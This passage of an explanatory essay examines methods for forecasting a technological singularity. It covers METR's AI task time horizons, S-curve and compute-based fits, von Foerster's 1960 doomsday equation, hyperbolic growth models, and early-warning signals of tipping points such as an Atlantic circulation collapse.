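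The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and evolution use computation so differently from machines that their totals can't be used to estimate how much a machine needs. If so, the threshold could be anywhere, or might depend on ideas that more computing power can't replace. Cotra's wide distribution allows for some of this uncertainty, but its shape still depends on which comparisons she chose to include.

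### Task time horizons

Computing power is an input to AI, so forecasters would rather extrapolate what AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure of this called the task time horizon. It is the length of the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The AI usually works several times faster. The task time horizon is unrelated to the forecast horizon.

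METR's researchers pay skilled programmers to attempt a set of software tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person about 45 minutes. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and the researchers fit the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly p falls as t increases. The task time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

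Performance varies widely around the average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a task time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike most jobs, the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who already knows it.

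*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the task time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that growth has sped up from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

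METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months. The table starts from a 40-hour week and applies the threshold calculation to three longer tasks.

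| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | 3.3 years | 6.4 years |

Nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to Good's ultraintelligent machine. The dates also depend on how reliable the machine must be. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, but 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about an hour. If that tenfold gap persists, requiring 80 per cent success adds more than three doublings to every row, or about a year at the current pace.

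This scale may not measure some abilities. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an intelligence explosion requires good judgement about what to research next, a date forecast from progress on checkable software tasks could be too early.

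### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

The measurements themselves are rough, and a few tasks can change them a lot. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out the tasks published online. Anthropic, which makes the model, said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model was very good at a handful of them.

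The shape of the fitted curve can also make a better record produce a shorter time horizon. When METR treated Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its few real failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so the curve reached 50 per cent success at a longer task length.

These errors have a limited effect on a forecast date. METR's time horizons often have a margin of error of a factor of two in either direction, which moves the date by one doubling, or 3.6 months at the current pace. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every remaining doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the task time horizons could all be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed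 by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to better programmers, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

A deeper criticism is that equal doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal improvements in ability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to METR's results for 26 AI models. The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger one to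 raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 period, with task time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the estimates for the strongest models hardly changed. They do not dispute that the measured growth was exponential. Their result is a problem mainly for extrapolation, because nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks that take months or years. Even if ability improves at its usual pace, the task time horizon could rise sharply if the curve has another flat stretch there, or stall if it has a steep one.

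One more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI ability has a unit that is constant in this way. That undermines general claims about whether AI is speeding up. It matters less to a forecaster predicting when AI will reach a particular score on a particular test, though that score is a poor stand-in for the Singularity.

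### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Exponential growth usually ends, and many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to METR's data:

h(t) = C/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

C is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. The estimated t₀ was 6 June 2025, so on this curve AI was already past its fastest growth.

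An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released two months before the inflection date, had a task time horizon of around 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released two months after it, had one of 137 minutes. These figures put the ceiling at roughly four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, a figure given in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), but the fit left that model out. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By November the best models had reached about ten times the ceiling.

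Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model, in which AI models' basic ability and their ability to reason step by step each follow an S-curve, and overall ability depends on the product of the two. Its curve stayed close to METR's trend until early July 2026 and then levelled off, but METR's November results show no levelling. Ge and colleagues had presented their curves as a plausible alternative, not as a firm forecast, and they allowed that new breakthroughs could keep growth going. The continued growth therefore refutes their dates, but not the idea that AI advances through a series of separate breakthroughs.

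Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential when they measured errors in hours and minutes. That measure gives most weight to the latest models. METR had fitted its curve using logarithms, so that a 10 per cent error counted equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this difference made the comparison unfair.

Early data cannot show whether growth is exponential or will level off, because long before t₀ the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential Ce^(k(t − t₀)). The percentage by which it falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 10 per cent of the ceiling it is 10 per cent lower, and at half the ceiling it is half as high. If measurements could be off by a factor of two, a forecaster might not notice the slowdown until AI was halfway to the ceiling. Growth past the ceiling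 that one S-curve predicted would not be evidence against a higher ceiling.

### If computing power grows more slowly

Progress could also slow for reasons that past data don't show. Whitfill and colleagues model AI progress as a result of what companies put into it, much as Wright's law does for cost. In their model, the task time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of the computing power that companies use for research and training. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the doubling time of the horizon doubles, for example from 3.6 to 7.2 months.

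They combined this with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. A task time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. This delay is longer because AI would take longer to reach one month at 80 per cent reliability, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

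These dates assume the old seven-month doubling time. At the current pace, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2027, before the projected slowdown, and with 80 per cent reliability in about 2028 if the tenfold gap persists. Most of the seven-year delay for this threshold would then disappear, though a slowdown would still delay more distant ones.

The evidence for the proportional rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in the computing power used to train them. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within the families, though the trend levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The rule also assumes that better algorithms come only from more experiments on more computers. This excludes an intelligence explosion in which AI researchers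 improve the software without extra hardware, so the model cannot forecast when one might start.

### Above the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks, much as examiners can compare students who took different exams. Forecasters can keep using the index after the best models have mastered some of the benchmarks, but a point on its scale has no everyday meaning.

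Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was above that trend and five points higher than the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain would have taken about four months at the earlier rate, but the two models came out about two months apart. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score within days, so the jump is unlikely to be a fluke in one company's model.

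How a forecaster should respond to the gain depends on the model behind the trend. A forecaster who expects scores to return to a straight trend line would leave the date unchanged. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk model, the gain is permanent, so the date moves a few months closer. If the slope has changed, the effect is much larger, because doubling the rate of progress halves the remaining time. A forecaster cannot tell which case applies from two scores in one month.

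Other evidence suggests that the slope has changed, at least for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information from the company. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold 20 years away at the old rate would be 10 years away at the doubled rate, and between 7 and 15 years away across that range. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most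 of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to AI research. If that contribution keeps growing, the rate of progress will keep rising, and dividing the remaining distance by today's rate will give a date that is too late. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

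## Fitting a date to accelerating growth

A trend with a constant growth rate gives a date only if the forecaster chooses a threshold. Some accelerating trends seem to make a threshold unnecessary, because the formula that fits them reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted such a formula to the world's population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world's population is about 8.3 billion.

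### Growth that reaches infinity

Let N be a growing quantity such as population. In exponential growth, its percentage growth rate r never changes:

dN/dt = rN, so N = N₀e^(rt).

N doubles every (ln 2)/r years. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate is proportional to N, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms:

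dN/dt = kN².

Dividing both sides by N² turns the left side into the rate at which 1/N falls. So 1/N falls by the same amount, k, every year, and it must reach zero on some date t*. This gives

1/N = k(t* − t), or N = C/(t* − t), where C = 1/k.

N becomes infinite at t*. Each doubling takes half the remaining time. With 64 years left, N doubles in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years.

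No real population or economy can reach infinite size, so growth must stop following the formula by t*, and may do so much earlier.

### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot started from the usual model of an animal population. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so the population grows more slowly as the bottle fills and then levels off. The researchers thought people were different because they can communicate and cooperate. With enough communication, humanity would act like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at overcoming hunger and disease, so it would grow faster.

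They assumed that the growth rate was a₀N^(1/m), and let the data determine a₀ and m. If m is 1, this is the hyperbolic equation above. They used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years. The method did not force m to be close to 1, so a value of 0.99 was striking.

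The stated error in the date was 5.5 years either way, which gives a range from 2021 to 2032. The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and points to the error range in the paper's small print. Even that range was much too narrow, because it measured how precisely the data fixed t* if the formula was right and left out the chance that population would stop following it.

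Later research gave some support to the idea that larger populations progress faster. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from one another. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer pointed out that by about 1500 the larger regions were more densely populated and had better technology. Eurasia and Africa together came first, then the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. We would expect this order if more people produce more ideas, but with so few regions, differences in climate or local crops could also explain it.

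### Three decades ahead of schedule

*Science*, which had published the paper, printed several critical letters in 1961. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) summarises the objections: the prediction was outlandish, no model supported it, and the formula was suspiciously simple. Demographers preferred to forecast births and deaths separately.

The formula had to fail well before 2026. The highest national birth rates at the time were around 50 per thousand people a year, so even if nobody died, the population could grow by only about 5 per cent a year. The formula requires growth to reach that limit in 2007, 20 years before doomsday.

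For three decades, though, the world had more people than the formula predicted.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. But for 2000, a 1958 United Nations projection of about 6.3 billion was much closer to the actual population than the formula's 7.0 billion.

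Accounts of when the formula failed differ by decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also quotes, says its accuracy began to falter around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says that growth began to leave the curve within a few years of the formula's publication. The accounts are compatible because growth rates changed before totals did. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s it was lower than the formula required. But the population was by then well above the curve and stayed above it until about 1993, so someone who watched only the totals would have noticed the failure almost two decades late.

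The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, while annual births fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people. The population took 121 years to grow from one billion to two, and another 48 years to reach four. If growth had stayed hyperbolic, the next doubling would have taken about 24 years, but it took 48.

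### Forecast or warning

Writers who looked back at the paper in 2026 disagreed about whether it was a forecast. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) calls the estimate "dead wrong". Javier Birchenall, in *Science*, also judged the paper as a prediction. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) objects that Birchenall missed the joke. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says it was meant to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself, and to urge people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

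Parts of the paper support Rocha. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". The authors also ran the formula backwards and reported, with evident amusement, that it put the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children, which is close to today's average. Time magazine's 1960 report listed further conditions, including that humanity avoid nuclear war and find an unlimited food supply.

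But the paper also claimed to predict doomsday to within about ten years, and expressed confidence that technology would keep everyone fed for at least three more generations. In 1962 its authors published a reply to critics, with a title that distinguished "projections" from "forecasts". A projection gives the consequences of a trend if it continues, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Their calculation was correct as a projection. To make it a forecast, they would have needed to estimate the probability that growth would stay on the curve until 2026, and they did not.

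The warning may have helped prevent what it described. Fear of overpopulation led some governments to promote birth control in the following decades. Birth rates also fell in countries that made little effort to reduce them, so warnings can explain only part of the decline.

### Checking the date along the way

A forecaster can test a hyperbola long before its final date. The percentage growth rate is kN, which equals 1/(t* − t), so

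time remaining = 1 / growth rate.

The table applies this to world population.

| Year | Growth rate | Time remaining | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 2.1% | 48 years | 2016 |
| 1990 | 1.8% | 56 years | 2046 |
| 2000 | 1.35% | 74 years | 2074 |
| 2026 | 0.85% | 118 years | 2144 |

If growth is hyperbolic, the implied date stays the same. If growth is exponential, the time remaining stays the same, so the date moves one year later every year. If growth is slower than exponential, the date moves later by more than a year every year. In the 22 years from 1968 to 1990, the date moved 30 years later, which clearly showed that growth was no longer even exponential. The world still had more people in 1990 than the 1960 formula predicted.

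The estimated time remaining depends on which curve growth follows. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds that world economic output between the years 1 and 1973 fits C/(t* − t)², where t* is the final date. This curve can arise when population and output per person follow separate hyperbolas with the same final date, because total output is their product. The growth rate is then 2/(t* − t), so the time remaining is 2 divided by the growth rate, instead of 1 divided by the growth rate as for a simple hyperbola. If output grows by 3 per cent a year, the simple hyperbola gives 33 years and the squared one gives 67. A forecaster who knows today's growth rate exactly can therefore still be wrong by decades if they choose the wrong curve.

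### Later attempts

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette found that both population and economic output pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Their range does not overlap with von Foerster's, though both studies used similar population histories. Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and thought this showed that the world was already entering a new regime. Their forecast is hard to test because they count even a slowdown as a sign that the predicted change has begun.

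The physicist Victor Yakovenko tried to keep the hyperbola and explain the slowdown as well. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, plotted 1/N, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic. From about 1700 the line headed for zero in 2030, but in this century it has bent away. Yakovenko described the bend with a formula that amounts to

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²).

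Far from 2030, this formula gives almost the same curve as the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, the added 32² keeps the denominator above zero, so the curve peaks instead of rising to infinity. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) therefore predicts that the world's population will start falling after 2030.

The 2030 date for the population peak is probably decades too early. Yakovenko's formula implies a growth rate of (2030 − t)/((2030 − t)² + 32²) in year t, or 0.38 per cent in 2026, and the actual rate is more than twice as high. Births still exceed deaths by about 70 million a year, and this surplus would have to disappear within four years for the population to peak in 2030. According to Hart, the best current estimates put the peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

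In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added randomness to the hyperbolic model of growth. In his version, the growth rate of world output tends to rise with output, but random shocks also push output up or down at every moment. The effects of a shock accumulate, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and simulated many possible futures. The date when output became infinite varied between runs, with a median of 2047.

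Roodman's spread of dates is valid only if the economy follows this kind of model, and recent growth gives reason to doubt that it does. A squared hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, with no shocks, would have required growth of about 7 per cent a year in 2020, but the world economy had been growing at about 3 per cent for decades. The oldest data are also very rough, because researchers mostly infer output in 10,000 BCE from guesses about population. Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent steady growth suggests, and did not expect output to become infinite. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, the economy could also collapse.

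In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson described much the same history without any infinities, as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. In round numbers, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 280 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. If another transition sped it up by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

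Hanson's account makes the date harder to forecast. Hyperbolic growth speeds up visibly before t*, but growth could be steady, or even slowing, until shortly before a new mode replaces the old one. The fall in population growth since the 1960s therefore refutes von Foerster's curve but is little evidence for or against Hanson's next mode. Hanson noted that each mode had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over, and inferred that a new one might appear within about a century. He called this evidence weak, and it comes from only two transitions.

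### Choosing what to extrapolate

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Alexander Chislenko argued that forecasters keep extrapolating whichever quantity is about to peak. He had once calculated with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. In Chislenko's account, forecasters first watched the population explosion. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to the explosive growth of that one quantity, and people forgot that they had recently been just as excited about another.

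This would happen even if every quantity followed an S-curve. A quantity on an S-curve grows by the largest amount per year, and so attracts the most attention, just before its growth starts to slow. A forecaster who searches many quantities for the most dramatic growth will therefore tend to pick ones that are about to slow down. Von Foerster's paper, for example, came out within a decade of the peak in population growth.

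Chislenko's argument is a reason to distrust a singularity date fitted to a single fast-growing quantity. It doesn't rule out that one of these quantities will eventually explode, because the same bias would exist if one did. To judge whether a quantity will explode or slow down first, a forecaster has to ask what causes its growth and whether that cause will last.

### Turning money into researchers

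For most of history, more people produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people, who produced still more ideas. This loop broke in the twentieth century, when richer societies began to have fewer children. Technology still produced wealth, but wealth no longer produced many more people who could do research. The essay *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this as the cancellation of the singularity. Alexander suggests that AI could repair the loop by turning money into researchers. A company that can run a capable AI researcher on a computer can get another by buying a second computer, without waiting twenty years for a child to grow up.

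Suppose output Y grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. If that number is fixed, growth is exponential. If society instead spends a constant share of output on AI researchers at a constant price, their number is proportional to Y. Then dY/dt = kY², which is von Foerster's equation with machines in place of people.

The weak point is the assumption that research stays equally hard. In 1998 Hanson objected that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks had become harder too. To include this, suppose that a 1 per cent improvement takes Y^q times as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to Y^(1 − q), which allows three outcomes:

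- If q is below 1, growth accelerates and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.
- If q is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If q is above 1, growth slows down.

AI researchers would bring the singularity back only if their number grew faster than their work got harder. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments could also stop growth from accelerating, much as falling birth rates did.

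While the feedback is still weak, its strength is very hard to measure, but the date depends on it. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the doomsday hyperbola from a model with both an exponential part and a feedback part:

dy/dt = (y + Ky²)/τ.

Here y is the growing quantity, 1/τ is its growth rate without feedback, and K is the strength of the feedback. If y starts at y₀, it becomes infinite after τ × ln(1 + 1/(Ky₀)) years. Suppose growth without feedback is 20 per cent a year, so τ is 5 years. If Ky₀ is 0.01, the growth rate today is 20.2 per cent and the singularity is 23 years away. If Ky₀ is 0.001, the growth rate is 20.02 per cent and the singularity is more than 34 years away. The two dates are 11 years apart, but few economic or technical statistics are accurate enough to distinguish a growth rate of 20.2 per cent from one of 20.02 per cent.

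The equation is also an approximation that holds only while Ky is small, and Ky stops being small before the predicted date. The feedback is stronger in the full model, so the true date would be earlier.

Measurements of AI show a much larger change in growth rate, but they provide too few separate rates to determine a curve. METR's task time horizon grew threefold a year before 2024 and has grown tenfold a year since. These are continuous growth rates of 1.10 and 2.30 a year, and their inverses are 0.91 and 0.43 years. For any curve in the hyperbolic family, the inverse of the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. If each rate applies to the middle of its period, mid-2021 and spring 2025, the line reaches zero in about 2029.

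That date deserves little trust, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Two of Hanson's exponential modes would fit the same pair of rates and give no date. If growth follows the hyperbola, the doubling time must fall from 3.6 months to about six weeks by the middle of 2027, but if AI has only switched to a faster exponential, the doubling time will stay near 3.6 months.

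## When change is faster than observation and response

If AI progress keeps accelerating, each stage will leave less time to notice it and act. Forecasters may get only a few measurements before the Singularity, and those may be out of date by the time anyone sees them. Even a correct warning is of little use if responding takes longer than the time left.

### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose a measure of AI ability takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. The doublings take 12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … months, which adds up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into five years, as in hyperbolic growth. If the figure is 90 per cent instead of 80, the total is 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months.

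| Doubling | Length at 80% | Time left afterwards | Length at 90% | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 48 months | 12 months | 108 months |
| 2nd | 9.6 | 38 | 10.8 | 97 |
| 3rd | 7.7 | 31 | 9.7 | 87 |
| 4th | 6.1 | 25 | 8.7 | 79 |
| 5th | 4.9 | 20 | 7.9 | 71 |

The second doubling takes only 1.2 months longer in the slower case, yet the end date is five years later. A forecaster who can date each doubling only to within a month could not tell the cases apart at that stage. The fifth doubling takes three months longer, which is much easier to detect, but by then only about 20 months remain in the faster case.

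Infrequent measurements make this worse. In the faster case, someone who measured once a year would find that ability had grown 2-fold, 5-fold, 17-fold and then 148-fold since the start, and the fifth measurement would fall on the end date.

If the Singularity requires only ten doublings, it arrives after 54 months in the faster case and 78 months in the slower one. The gap is then two years instead of five, because most of the difference comes from later doublings.

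### Old data and slow responses

If a quantity doubles every T months and the latest figure is d months old, the true level is 2^(d/T) times that figure. In early March 2020, Covid-19 infections in parts of Europe were doubling about every three days. Infected people typically took around ten days to develop symptoms, get a test and appear in the statistics, so the true number of infections was about ten times the reported number, even if testing missed nobody.

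The same delay therefore matters more when growth is faster. Suppose outsiders can test AI models only six months after companies build them. When METR's task time horizon doubled every seven months, the companies' newest models would have had time horizons 1.8 times as long as those of the newest public models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would be 3.2 times as long.

Tests also take time to prepare. METR would need a year to time people on a task that takes a year. At the current pace, AI's task time horizon would grow tenfold in that time. Asking experts to estimate how long the task takes is quicker but less reliable.

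Governments usually respond more slowly still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. Over 40 months at the current pace, the task time horizon would grow from a working week to a 40-year career.

Governments can act much faster in an emergency, as many did in March 2020 when they closed schools within days of deciding that the danger was serious. How much warning they need depends on what they want to do. A month might be long enough to order one company to pause a project, but not to negotiate an international treaty.

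### Why systems slow down near a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system shifts quickly to a different state. Growth trends may not reveal it in advance, but some systems change measurably beforehand. For example, they can take longer to recover from disturbances. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. As the bowl flattens, the ball returns more slowly, and once the bowl is flat, it does not return at all.

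Let α be the rate at which a system recovers, so that the effect of a push shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt). Small random pushes of strength σ keep disturbing it. Its variance is then

σ²/(2α),

and the correlation between two measurements taken a time Δt apart, known as the autocorrelation, is

e^(−αΔt).

The variance and the correlation between one year and the next both rise as the recovery rate α falls. If α drops from 1 to 0.1 a year, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and they can look for it without knowing exactly how the system works.

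Some go further and use it to estimate a date. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual method. Near the most commonly studied kind of tipping point, if conditions worsen at a steady rate, α² falls in a straight line and reaches zero there. A forecaster can extend the line to estimate the date.

The date is very sensitive to errors in α. If α² has fallen from 4 to 3 in the past 50 years, the line reaches zero in another 150 years. An error of just over 3 per cent in the latest α would change that to 117 years if α² is really 2.8, or to 200 years if it is 3.2.

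### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. If it collapsed, the climate around the North Atlantic would change severely. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used critical slowing down to estimate when the collapse might happen.

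Scientists have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used the surface temperature of part of the North Atlantic since 1870 as a substitute. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming, and calculated the variance and autocorrelation over 50-year periods. Both had risen above their normal range by about 1970. Each result describes the middle of its period, so the value calculated from data up to 2020 describes 1995.

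The Ditlevsens estimated that the circulation would reach its tipping point in 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109. The range first reported was 2025 to 2095, according to ScienceBlog's account of the dispute. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) explain in the notes to their data archive, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, that a line of their code had partly used the previous month's observation instead of the current one. Correcting the error moved the estimate by eight years.

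When the Ditlevsens subtracted the global average from their data once instead of twice, the estimate moved from 2065 to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288. This was a larger change than the coding error caused. They preferred to subtract it twice because the result agreed better with more direct measurements of the circulation from 1957 to 2004.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the same method to other temperature records and other indirect measures of the circulation. Once they allowed for the uncertainty in the data, they found that the circulation could tip as early as 2050 or not at all.

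One reason is that ships measured the sea surface in few places in the nineteenth century, so researchers have to fill gaps in the data. The method used for the Ditlevsens' record smooths out fluctuations where measurements are scarce. Part of the rise in the record's variance therefore comes from improved coverage rather than changes in the ocean.

Ben-Yami and colleagues also tested whether the Ditlevsens' method raises false alarms. They generated 10,000 data series from an artificial system that cannot tip. The method gave a tipping date for every one, because it assumes that a tipping point is coming and estimates only the date.

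The Ditlevsens pointed out that their model fitted the temperature record closely. But when Ben-Yami and colleagues generated data from a slightly different model of the circulation, the Ditlevsens' equation fitted those data about as well and tended to give dates that were too early. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the predicted date is right.

Ben-Yami and colleagues do not dispute that the circulation may be losing stability. When they allow for the same errors in the data, signs of slower recovery remain significant, though the size of the trend is uncertain. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) concludes that a tipping point is getting closer. But *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that none of the climate models in the latest major international comparison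 showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has become less confident in that result. The evidence that the circulation has become less stable is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

Longer records would help, but the ocean changes so slowly that they would have to be very long. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found signals up to 250 years before a collapse in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. In the simulations in *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), the standard signals were no better than chance at distinguishing, 200 years ahead, the runs that tipped from those that did not.

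Knowing the mechanism can suggest more specific warning signs. In a detailed ocean simulation described in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites could detect a jump like that almost at once, but nobody knows whether the real ocean would behave the same way.

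### When warning signals fail

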